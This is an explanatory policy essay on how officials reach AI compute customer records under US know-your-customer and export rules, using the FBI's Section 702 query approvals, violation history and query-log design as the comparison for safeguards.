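# Auditing and logging government queries of compute customer records

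## Compute customer records and how officials reach them

Companies that train or run large AI models often rent computing power from a cloud provider or a firm that operates data centers full of specialized chips. A compute customer record contains the customer's name, owner, payment details, location and volume of use, but not the data or models that the customer processes. Providers have always kept some of this information, at least for billing. Since 2021 the US government has been working on know-your-customer (KYC) rules for these providers. Such rules, which banks have followed for decades, require a business to verify and record a customer's identity before or while serving that customer.

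KYC rules exist so that officials can find out who is renting compute. An official could use that access to investigate a suspected smuggler, but could also misuse it to look up a competitor of a friend's company. Other fields have developed safeguards against such misuse: prior approval with written reasons, a query log (a record of who searched, for what, when and why), compliance audits, review by inspectors general and courts, and published statistics. No registry of compute customers yet has a track record showing how well these safeguards work there, so the evidence has to come from older systems, above all from the FBI's searches of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

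### What one lookup reveals

An official at an export-control agency might want to know which company rented the largest block of AI chips at a certain data center last month. The answer might be a firm that rented 4,000 chips for thirty days and paid from its foreign parent company's account.

The official can estimate how much computation the chips performed without seeing a model or any data. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice, 4,000 of these chips perform roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations over thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds. This total gives the approximate scale of the model if the firm was training one, and the timing helps to establish whether it was. A load that starts on one day, runs flat and stops on another looks like a training run, while a load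 that rises and falls with the working day looks like a service answering users. The payment details show who is funding the work, and the end date suggests when a new model might appear.

For an AI developer, all of this can be a trade secret. A rival or an investor would pay to know that an unannounced training run finished last week. A critic, such as a small research group that rents chips to test a government contractor's model, may not want the contractor's friends in government to know who pays its bills. A foreign client, such as a bank or a ministry, may find its spending on American computing brought up in a trade dispute, though the provider collected the record for an unrelated purpose.

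### The customer-identification proposal of January 2024

The most detailed US design for such records is a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. It covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning servers that customers rent to run their own software and store their own data. According to the proposal, foreign hackers rent American servers, do their damage and move to new ones. Many rent through foreign resellers who may not track identity at all, so when investigators serve legal process, they find little. The rule was partly meant to ensure that records would exist when investigators demanded them.

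A January 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. An October 2023 order also called for providers to tell Commerce whenever a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, and to hold their foreign resellers to the same identity checks.

The resulting proposal would have produced two sets of records. Each provider would have kept files on every foreign account holder through its own customer identification program, and the Department of Commerce would have held the reports on training runs. According to Lisa Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, those reports would have disclosed the training run's existence and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses,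 telephone numbers and IP addresses. The definitions in the draft, Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, require a "beneficial owner" to be an individual, which suggests Commerce wanted providers to identify the people behind shell companies.

This would have substantially changed which customer records exist to be searched. In response to an earlier call for comments, companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that providers had no uniform set of customer data, and that an email address and a payment method were the usual minimum. Some doubted the whole idea because a capable attacker can get around an identity check. Others warned that a separate power in the proposal, which would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts from particular countries or persons, would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

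The 2021 order told Commerce to include methods for limiting third parties' access to the collected information, except where access is lawful and consistent with the order. These methods restrain a provider who might sell or leak the files, but not a Commerce employee who searches the training-run reports after they arrive.

The proposal's standing has since weakened. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the original basis for the training-run reports. The identity checks rest on the 2021 order, which dates from Trump's first term. Lu, writing in fall 2025, still treats the rule as a draft. The proposal is best read as a detailed design for a compute customer registry, and it doesn't show how one would work in practice.

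### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Export law long gave data centers little reason to ask who their remote customers were. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity over a grid or a cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not lawfully buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in a third country.

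That changed during 2026. In January, Commerce published a rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China. It made it a condition that the recipient run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. By June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was advising exporters and resellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of their customers and end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19, 2026.

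Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by ignoring signs of such use.

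Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is about 990 × 16, or some 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The firm with 4,000 chips in the example above would have more than five times that number. The count covers a single data center or several linked ones that share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer across networked sites.

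The rule requires less record-keeping than one might expect. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries must vet their customers thoroughly, including finding out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries. An operator that wants to serve a covered customer above the threshold must apply for a license, and Commerce decides case by case. Operators that had such customers before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also creates a narrow reporting duty. It adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the US if the exporter reports them.

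The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary describes no central registry of customers and no system through which officials could search an operator's files. Operators and exporters hold the due-diligence files, and Commerce holds the license applications and shipment reports. The rule also amends the parts of the regulations on license applications, reporting and record-keeping. The record-keeping part generally requires records of export transactions to be kept for five years.

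Still, the control could affect operators considerably. To apply the threshold, an operator has to know where each large customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, which is most of what a compute customer record contains. A single check at sign-up is not enough, because the control also applies when a data center changes its use of the chips after the original export, according to Morrison Foerster. There is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media. An operator that relies on it also needs some idea of what the customer is doing with the chips.

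According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Agencies beyond the one that receives the license applications are thus already interested in who rents chips. Morrison Foerster also points to "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave such companies remote access. If Commerce acts on those assertions, customer files from before November 2026 become possible evidence. The rule may still change, because the comment period runs to January 19, 2027.

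### Three routes to the same record

Officials can access a compute customer record in three ways, and which one they use determines who can log the search.

The simplest way for officials to reach customer records is to search those an agency already holds. Commerce would have received training-run reports under the 2024 proposal, and it does receive license applications and shipment reports under the 2026 rule. Once an agency has such records on its system, an analyst can search them by name, owner or bank account as often as the system permits. The provider does not learn of these searches, so no log of them exists unless the agency's own software keeps one.

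Alternatively, an official can serve a demand on the provider. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers firms that offer the public computer storage or processing services, a fair description of a cloud provider. It sets up a ladder:

- With a subpoena, which in many cases needs no judge, investigators can get a customer's name, address, session times, length and type of service, network addresses, and means and source of payment. This is close to the list of fields in the 2024 proposal.
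- For other records about the customer, such as detailed usage logs, they need a court order. A judge grants it on specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
- For the content of what the customer stores, the usual instrument is a warrant based on probable cause.

The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand a subscriber's name, address, length of service and billing records in terrorism and counterintelligence investigations. A senior FBI official signs the letter, and no judge sees it beforehand. The statute applies to providers of communication services, so a company that only rents out processors might argue that it is not covered.

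A demand leaves a record in at least two places, the agency that writes it and the provider that answers it. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), points out that federal law allows lawsuits against communication providers that improperly disclose customers' communications or records. A careful provider will therefore want to keep its copy as proof that it was legally required to comply. The customer may never learn of the demand, because the Stored Communications Act does not require the government to notify a customer whose records it obtains, and a gag order can stop the provider from doing so.

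The remaining possibility is a standing interface through which officials search records that stay on the provider's computers. Neither Commerce rule sets one up, but it is an obvious one to build if demands become frequent, because it saves both sides work. The design determines whether the provider can see the searches. The agency may prefer that it cannot, since a visible search would reveal a suspect's name to the company that does business with that suspect.

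| Route | Can the agency log it? | Can the provider log it? | Does a court have a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of records held by the agency | Yes, every search | No, only what it originally reported | No, unless a law gives a court that role |
| Demand served on the provider | Yes | Yes, every demand | For court orders and warrants; not for national security letters or most subpoenas |
| Standing interface to the provider's records | Yes | Only if the design shows it the searches | No, unless a law gives a court that role |

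The rows overlap in practice. When a provider answers a subpoena, the agency files the answer, and an analyst who searches that file a year later is searching agency-held records. The provider's log shows one demand no matter how many searches follow, so the number of demands is a poor measure of how often officials look at a customer's information.

### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but business records have long had little protection under it. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who hands information to a business cannot reasonably expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Federal law required the bank in *Miller* to keep its records, but the Court held that this made no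 difference to the customer's claim. By that reasoning, the government can subpoena a KYC file from a cloud provider, and the customer has no constitutional ground to object.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Prosecutors had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's mobile phone with a court order under the Stored Communications Act rather than a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for it. It reasoned that such records give a near-complete account of a person's movements and that phone users do not meaningfully choose to share them. The Court called its decision narrow and did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

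The better argument seems to be that a log of computing use differs from the location trail. The customer is usually a company, metered use is what it has agreed to pay for, and a record of rented chips reveals little about anyone's private life. The argument on the other side is that the provider's machines generate the log automatically, minute by minute, and over months it shows a developer's research program in some detail. This part of the question is still open, and a court could well treat a name on an invoice differently from a year of usage data.

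Lu draws a similar line, arguing that the third-party doctrine may limit protection for usage metrics but not for encrypted content, and that providers can be required to report objective figures such as processing power and training time. Her concern is with monitoring that goes beyond such figures. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and hold their own keys, and offer "confidential computing", which processes data inside isolated hardware that the cloud operator cannot see into. She argues that customers who take these steps keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even on someone else's machines. A provider that monitors customers only because the government told it to may also count as the government's agent, which would make its monitoring a government search. This argument is weak for billing data, since the provider needs that data anyway. It is stronger against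 the 2024 proposal's demand that providers report models with dangerous capabilities, because a provider cannot determine a model's capabilities from billing records.

Providers also have their own grounds to challenge government access to customer records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on request. The Court held that a hotel must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. Legislators would have to account for this ruling if they required cloud providers to give officials a standing interface to customer records.

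The Constitution gives the customer little protection, though. After *Miller*, Congress gave bank customers some protection back in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Limits on who may search compute customer records, and any duty to log the searches, will likewise have to come mostly from statutes and agency rules.

### Section 702 as the comparison

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), the court approved it for up to a year, and the government then directed communication providers to assist. The collection also includes messages that Americans send to foreign targets, and agencies can later search it for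 those Americans. A search using a term associated with an American citizen, resident or company is a "U.S. person query". According to the Congressional Research Service, the certification had to include procedures for such searches, the court had to find them consistent with the Fourth Amendment, and the statute placed numerous restrictions on the FBI in particular. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024 wrote approval, record-keeping and audit requirements for FBI queries into law.

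These arrangements have produced an unusually detailed public record of a search system's safeguards, written by people with access to the files. The court receives reports of violations, and the government often publishes the court's opinions some months later, with redactions, so outsiders can read how FBI searches broke the rules and how the court responded. But Section 702 data includes the content of messages, while compute customer records are business records with weaker constitutional protection, so a court that insists on safeguards for Section 702 queries may see no reason to require them for queries of compute records. The comparison is closest when Commerce searches reports it already holds, because Section 702 queries also run on data in the government's hands, where the provider can't see them. It is much less useful for subpoenas served on cloud providers.

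Section 702 was repealed automatically on June 12, 2026, because Congress had not renewed it, but collection continued under a transition clause that keeps existing court authorizations in effect until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court granted a one-year authorization in March 2026, which would carry the program into March 2027. The order was still unpublished when the Congressional Research Service described the situation on June 22. Until the authorization expires, the repealed provisions still apply to it and the court keeps its oversight. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two bills from earlier in the year show the wide disagreement in Congress. H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, and S. 3893 would require a warrant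 for searches that use Americans' identifiers.

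## Approval and written reasons before a search

Under an approval rule, an official must state the purpose of a search, check it against a legal standard and get a supervisor or lawyer to agree before the system shows any results. The order matters because an official who writes the reason afterwards can base it on what the search found. The FBI went through several versions of such a rule for its Section 702 searches between 2019 and 2024, and the early ones failed badly.

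### The FBI's query standard

With a few exceptions, an FBI query of Section 702 data must be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information, as defined by FISA". According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the procedures approved by the FISC turn this into three conditions:

- The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence information.
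- That person must know specific facts that make the query reasonably likely to find some.
- The search terms must be narrow enough that they don't pull in other material unnecessarily.

"Foreign intelligence information" means, roughly, information that relates to protecting the United States against attack, terrorism, spying and similar threats, or to its security and foreign affairs. If the information concerns a U.S. person, it must be necessary for those purposes, not just related to them. According to the yearly statistical report of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), the standard applies to all queries, whether the search term concerns an American or a foreigner, and the term can be a company's name.

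Suppose soldiers abroad recover a terrorist's phone and find an American number among the contacts. An agent on the case then searches the Section 702 data for that number. The query passes because the agent is trying to map a terrorist network, which is a proper purpose, the number's presence in the phone is a specific fact, and a search for that exact number is narrow. If the agent mistypes a digit, the query fails, because the agent knows nothing about the person who has the other number.

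In one improper query, an analyst ran a single search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. According to the FISC's opinion of April 2022, the analyst explained that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. That might have been a proper purpose, but it concerned the campaign rather than the donors. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. A lawyer who read the request beforehand could have stopped it by asking what the analyst knew about each donor.

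### The violations of 2020 to 2022

The FBI already had a legal standard for searches during its worst years, but at first its staff did not have to write down how a search met that standard. In 2018 the FISC noted that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center all required staff to explain U.S. person queries in writing, while the FBI did not. The court found that the FBI's procedures, as carried out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring a reason, but let users pick one from a drop-down list.

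The violations continued, and in 2022 the FISC found that the FBI had run about 278,000 improper queries (Marquis, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, 2025). FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, campaign donors and members of Congress. The court's April 2022 opinion also describes searches for people named in police homicide reports, including victims and their relatives. The public learned of this in May 2023, when the government released the opinion. *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023), a summary by the civil liberties group EPIC, quotes the court as calling the problems "persistent and widespread".

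The figure of 278,000 is a poor guide to how many FBI employees broke the rules, though it gives a better idea of how many people's names and numbers they searched without good reason. It counts search terms, and one bad decision can produce thousands of them. Reviewers also treat a whole batch as improper if any term in it fails, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). If two phone numbers out of fifty lack a justification, all fifty count as improper. The total may also include searches of data from other kinds of FISA surveillance. The government had told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that practically the same standard applied to those searches, according to the court's *FISC Order In Response to Querying Violations (2021)* (2023).

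Many of the errors came from a default setting in the FBI's systems that included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Agents looking for other records therefore searched that data without knowing. FBI witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI had chosen this setting so that staff wouldn't miss a threat. The batch tool multiplied the errors by letting a user run many search terms under one shared reason. Justice Department reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper queries from 2019 through 2021 to batch searches.

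The remaining cause was disagreement about what the standard meant. Some FBI staff thought they could check a whole group of people for damaging information without knowing anything about each person. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient" and found that the FBI and the Justice Department's lawyers still understood it differently. Approval by a colleague would not have solved this problem, because a supervisor with the same mistaken view would have approved the search.

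### The remedies of 2021 to 2024

The FBI made most of the changes before Congress required them, usually under pressure from the court or from Justice Department leaders.

The simplest change was to reverse the default, so that since summer 2021 users have had to opt in to search Section 702 data. The FBI ran 3,171,012 U.S. person queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half, a fall of 93 percent. In April 2022 the court said the new default was the only apparent explanation for the drop. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff are more cautious, and they seem to be right. Almost all the queries in the first half came from a few large batches that one user ran to look for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. The FBI had also begun to restrict large batches in June 2021.

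Under that restriction, an FBI attorney had to approve any batch of 100 or more queries. In September 2023 the FBI extended the rule to every batch. The number of batches fell from 51 in spring 2022 to one in fall 2023 and none that winter. Reviewers have found only a few improper batch queries since. FBI staff have resumed using the tool under the new rule, running 673 queries in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025.

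In March 2022 the FBI began requiring special approval for sensitive searches. The Deputy Director, the FBI's second-highest official, must approve a search on an elected official, a candidate, a political organization or a news organization. An FBI attorney can approve a search on a religious organization or its prominent members. Paul Abbate, Deputy Director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he read each request in detail and asked whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Some requests waited weeks or months. Even so, sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board's staff that it hadn't formally studied why, but suggested operational need and growing familiarity with the rules.

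The requirement for written reasons took the longest to get right. In fall 2021, after the court questioned the drop-down list, the FBI made users type out the specific facts behind each U.S. person query. Users could still run the search first and had to write the explanation only before opening the contents. Reviewers then found that some users had used workarounds to open the contents without writing an explanation. Since September 2023, the system has required the explanation before it runs the search. Justice Department reviewers think writing down the facts makes agents consider whether a query meets the standard before they run it. The share of reviewed queries that did not meet the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to under 1 percent in the year after RISAA, although several other reforms took effect over the same years.

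RISAA, enacted on April 20, 2024, put most of these rules into law. It also added a broader rule that FBI staff must get approval from a supervisor or an attorney before any U.S. person query, unless they reasonably believe the query could help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm. They must also write down the facts that justify the query, and the FBI must keep that statement with the search term, the date and the searcher's identity. Political appointees may not take part in approving sensitive or batch queries. The law also bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

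The FBI went further than the law requires by letting only attorneys approve searches. The government's fact sheet, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, presents attorney approval as a requirement of RISAA, but later FBI leaders could give the job to supervisors without a change in the law. The FBI considered doing so in 2025 and decided against it for the time being.

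An agent in a field office fills in a form and sends it to the office's lawyer. The agent then opts in to Section 702 data, labels the term as a U.S. person's, states whether it is sensitive, types the justification and enters the lawyer's name and the date of approval. Because the form and the search system are separate, users can run a search without approval or one that differs from what the lawyer approved. In the first year under RISAA, users ran 49 otherwise proper queries without a lawyer's approval, 23 of them in the first two months. Another 68 queries failed to meet the query standard. In 37 of those the user had made a typing error, and in 13 the user had searched more widely than the lawyer had approved. Software that copied the approved terms into the search would prevent most such errors, but witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the FBI's main system is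 too old to take in the forms.

### What the fall in searches shows

The official counts run from December to November:

| Twelve months ending in November | FBI U.S. person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures count unique search terms, so an agent who runs the same name ten times adds one to the total. The government adopted this method in its report for 2022, which gave 204,090 queries under the old method and 119,383 under the new one. Comparing an old figure with a new one therefore exaggerates the fall. The audits use a third method, which includes repeats, and by that count Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 U.S. person queries from the first year under RISAA.

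The FBI's changes of September 2023 are a likelier cause of the 2024 drop in its queries than RISAA. That month, the FBI began to require reasons before each search and a lawyer's approval for every batch, and it removed FISA data from a popular tool that searched many databases at once. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence credits RISAA with much of the drop, according to its announcement in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*, but RISAA became law almost five months into that reporting year. At the previous year's pace, the FBI would have run about 22,000 queries in those months, yet it ran 5,518 in the whole year. Its rate of searching must therefore have fallen by at least three-quarters before RISAA became law.

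In April 2024 the FISC reasoned that the decline in FBI searches for Americans' information by itself indicated less intrusion on their privacy. Agents who run fewer searches do usually see fewer people's messages, but the count doesn't measure whether the remaining searches are proper. It also depends on users labeling Americans correctly, and it omits searches run through a filtering tool, which the FBI didn't treat as queries. The Justice Department has heard anecdotally that some FBI staff now read through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. An agent who does that lowers the count and may see more private messages than a narrow search would have returned.

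The trend also depends on the base year. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, highlights a 94 percent drop from 2022 to 2025, but the count rose by about a third from 2024 to 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that the official statistical report describes the count as having "slightly increased" in that last year.

### The case for a judge

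Every person who approves these searches works for the FBI, and civil liberties groups argue that no internal approver can replace a judge. On November 12, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order before agencies search the data for Americans' private communications. A House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212–212 vote in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. Congress is again debating whether to restore Section 702, and Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

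The inspector general's findings give the groups some support. Abbate recalled refusing several sensitive requests, and another witness remembered two or three refusals. The FBI keeps no record of requests that the Deputy Director turns down, so nobody can tell how often this happens. RISAA's ban on political appointees is also narrow, since the FBI says its Director is the bureau's only political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, was not a career FBI employee, but the ban didn't apply to him because the FBI classed the post as a career position. The inspector general found no violation of the ban.

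A court ruling also supports the groups' position. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident, had already pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists when the government disclosed that it had used Section 702 data in his case. In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the collection but treated the later searches as a separate Fourth Amendment question and sent the case back to the trial court. In December 2024 the trial judge ruled that the government should have obtained a warrant before searching the data for Hasbajrami's communications, but allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

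The ruling became public in January 2025 but has not changed how the FBI works. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and in March 2025 the FISC approved FBI procedures that still rely on internal approval, so the legal question is unsettled. For compute customer records, the ruling is weak support at best, because it concerns the contents of private messages.

The main practical objection to a warrant is timing. Agents often search at the start of an inquiry, when they rarely have probable cause and don't know whether the data contains anything. Marquis describes a possible compromise in which agents could search freely but would need a court order to read the results, perhaps on the FBI's existing "reasonably likely" standard. According to an FBI letter that Nextgov/FCW obtained, 28 percent of the 7,413 queries in 2025 returned any data, which is about 2,100. From 2023 to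 2025, the court issued between 278 and 352 individual FISA orders a year based on probable cause. Requiring an order before reading would thus mean at least six times as many individual orders, which is a large but probably manageable burden. Requiring a warrant before every search would mean more than twenty times as many.

Congress has already tried a narrow version of the compromise. Starting in 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several cases where it should have. When the government reported that FBI staff had run no U.S. person searches of this kind in three months, the court said this "strains credulity". The FBI decided which searches needed an order, and a general warrant rule would have the same weakness if agents still labeled their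 own searches.

### The risk of too few searches

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff raise the opposite concern, that FBI personnel may now avoid lawful searches and miss threats. The Justice Department told the staff that possible reasons include the paperwork, fatigue from repeated audits and fear of discipline for honest mistakes. Witnesses told the inspector general that some colleagues spoke of "FISA jail". Many queries return nothing, so an agent may well decide that a search isn't worth filling out a long form.

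This evidence is thin. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why searches fell. The witnesses who run queries described other people's reluctance, not their own. One mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 queries, including those on foreigners, since June 2023. Staff there reported no unreasonable burden, and agents liked having the lawyer's backing on record. The NSA required prior approval for U.S. person queries well before RISAA, and its use of those queries grew in 2024.

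The share of searches that returned data fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025. Applied to the yearly counts, these shares give about 2,100 successful queries in each year, even though agents ran roughly 1,900 more queries in 2025. If agents had been holding back many valuable searches in 2024, the number of successful ones would probably have risen as they ran more. This is only a rough check, because a single result can matter more than a thousand others and an empty result can clear a suspect, but it suggests that the approval rules have hindered investigations only modestly so far. An agency could learn more by recording the requests that staff abandon and those that approvers refuse.

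### Approval levels for compute customer records

If Congress copied RISAA's approval duty without changes, the duty would protect few of the people in a compute customer registry, because it applies only to U.S. person queries and both Commerce rules are mainly about foreign customers. It would make more sense to base the level of approval on how much a search reveals.

A search for one company's name returns roughly what investigators can get from a provider with a subpoena. Licensing staff would need to run such searches every day, so a typed reason tied to an open application or case could be enough, with a supervisor's approval when there is neither. Searches for a news organization, a political group or a research lab that tests government contractors' models should require a lawyer's approval, for the same reason that the FBI singles out sensitive searches.

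A company's usage history reveals more than its basic account details, and investigators need a court order to get detailed logs from a provider. If an agency needed only a supervisor's approval to read the same logs in its own files, it would have a strong incentive to collect them all in advance. At a minimum, a lawyer from outside the investigating team should approve each search and limit it to stated dates, and criminal investigators should still need a court order.

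This scheme is harder to apply to a search of the whole registry. An export official might ask for every customer that rented more than 760 H100 chips and paid from a certain country. The official can't have specific facts about each customer beforehand, so the search would fail the FBI's standard, as the donor search did. But it may be the most useful search for enforcing the remote-access rule. A senior lawyer or a court could approve the criteria instead of the names, and the system could first return only the number of matches. The official could then ask for the names if there were 12 matches, but 3,000 would probably mean the criteria were too broad.

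## What a query log records

A query log records the searches an official actually ran, which may differ from those planned on the approval form. Someone who suspects misconduct may read the log a year later, with no knowledge of the case. Designers have to anticipate that reader's questions, because details the system didn't record at the time are usually lost.

### The fields of a useful entry

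The table gives an invented entry for a search of compute customer records. In this example, an enforcement analyst suspects that a customer's data center needed a license under the remote-access rule of November 2026.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | M. Alvarez, staff number 20771 | Who has to explain the search? |
| Agency | Export-control agency, enforcement unit | Whose rules applied? |
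| Time | March 9, 2027, 10:42:17 | Was the case open, and had the approval come through? |
| Search term | "Halvern Systems Pte Ltd", exact match, usage for February 2027 only | Was the search as narrow as the reason allowed? |
| Records returned | 3 accounts (5518, 5519, 7204) | How much did the search expose? |
| Records opened | Account 5518: payment source and monthly usage | What did the user read? |
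| Case number | EE-2027-0146 | Does a separate file support the reason? |
| Legal basis | Enforcement of section 744.24 of the export regulations | Which legal standard did the search have to meet? |
| Written reason | "Data center's filing of March 4 shows this customer used about 4,000 H100s in February. A Macau company paid the invoice. Checking whether it is the ultimate parent." | What did the user know beforehand? |
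| Approver | R. Osei, agency lawyer, March 9, 10:15 | Did someone with authority agree to this search? |
| Export | Payment details for account 5518, saved to the case file | Where do copies exist outside the system? |
| Onward sharing | Treasury sanctions office, March 11 | Who else must delete the data if the search was improper? |

A poor log might record the same search as "analyst3, March 9, Halvern, investigation". A reviewer could not disprove "investigation", since everyone in an enforcement unit is investigating something. Alvarez gave three details that a reviewer can check against documents: the March 4 filing, the number of chips and the payer in Macau. If Alvarez had made them up to look into a friend's competitor, the reviewer would find that the filing did not exist or concerned another company.

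The other gaps in the poor entry matter too. If several people share the "analyst3" account, each of them can deny having run the search. If the search for "Halvern" didn't require an exact match, it might have returned forty companies. Without a list of opened records, a reviewer can't tell whether the user only glanced at the results page or spent an afternoon reading a rival's usage history. This last gap matters most for broad searches, because an official may have a good reason to list every customer above the chip threshold but no reason to open one firm's payment details.

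A reviewer also needs to compare the approval with the exact search term. An entry that said only "approved" would hide the error of FBI users who searched more widely than their lawyer had allowed. The system must also let users add to an entry without changing what is already there, because the export and sharing fields are filled in after the search. Alvarez, for example, passed the data to the Treasury two days later.

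### What the law requires at a minimum

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data. Article 25 requires automated systems to log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases such data. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, "as far as possible", who looked at the data and who received it. The article doesn't mention the search term, an approver or how long to keep the log.

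The duty to log a justification is weak because recital 57 of the directive says it should be possible to establish the justification from the searcher's identity. An agency could therefore argue that it complies by logging the searcher's name and asking for a reason later, when the searcher already knows what the search found. The directive also gave member states until May 2023 to make some older systems comply, and until May 2026 in exceptional cases, which suggests that adding a log to an existing database is hard.

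Much of a compute customer registry would fall outside Article 25. The directive applies only to data about people, so it would cover a beneficial owner's name but usually not a company's chip usage. It also applies only to authorities that deal with crime, and an export-licensing office may not count as one.

The Section 702 statute, as published by GovInfo, requires even less. Under the querying procedures it mandates, agencies must keep a record of each U.S. person query term, but the record doesn't have to include the time, the user or the reason for the query. RISAA later required the FBI, but not the other agencies, to record these.

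In 2018 the FBI proposed to keep a record of all its search terms without marking which ones belonged to Americans. Judge James Boasberg of the FISC found that this did not satisfy the statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*. The government appealed, and in July 2019 a three-judge review court agreed with Boasberg in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*, available on FindLaw. A reviewer can't tell from a complete list of search terms how often agents searched for Americans unless the user or the software marks those terms at the time. A compute registry would need similar labels for domestic customers, news organizations and any other group that gets extra protection.

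### Germany's automated subscriber searches

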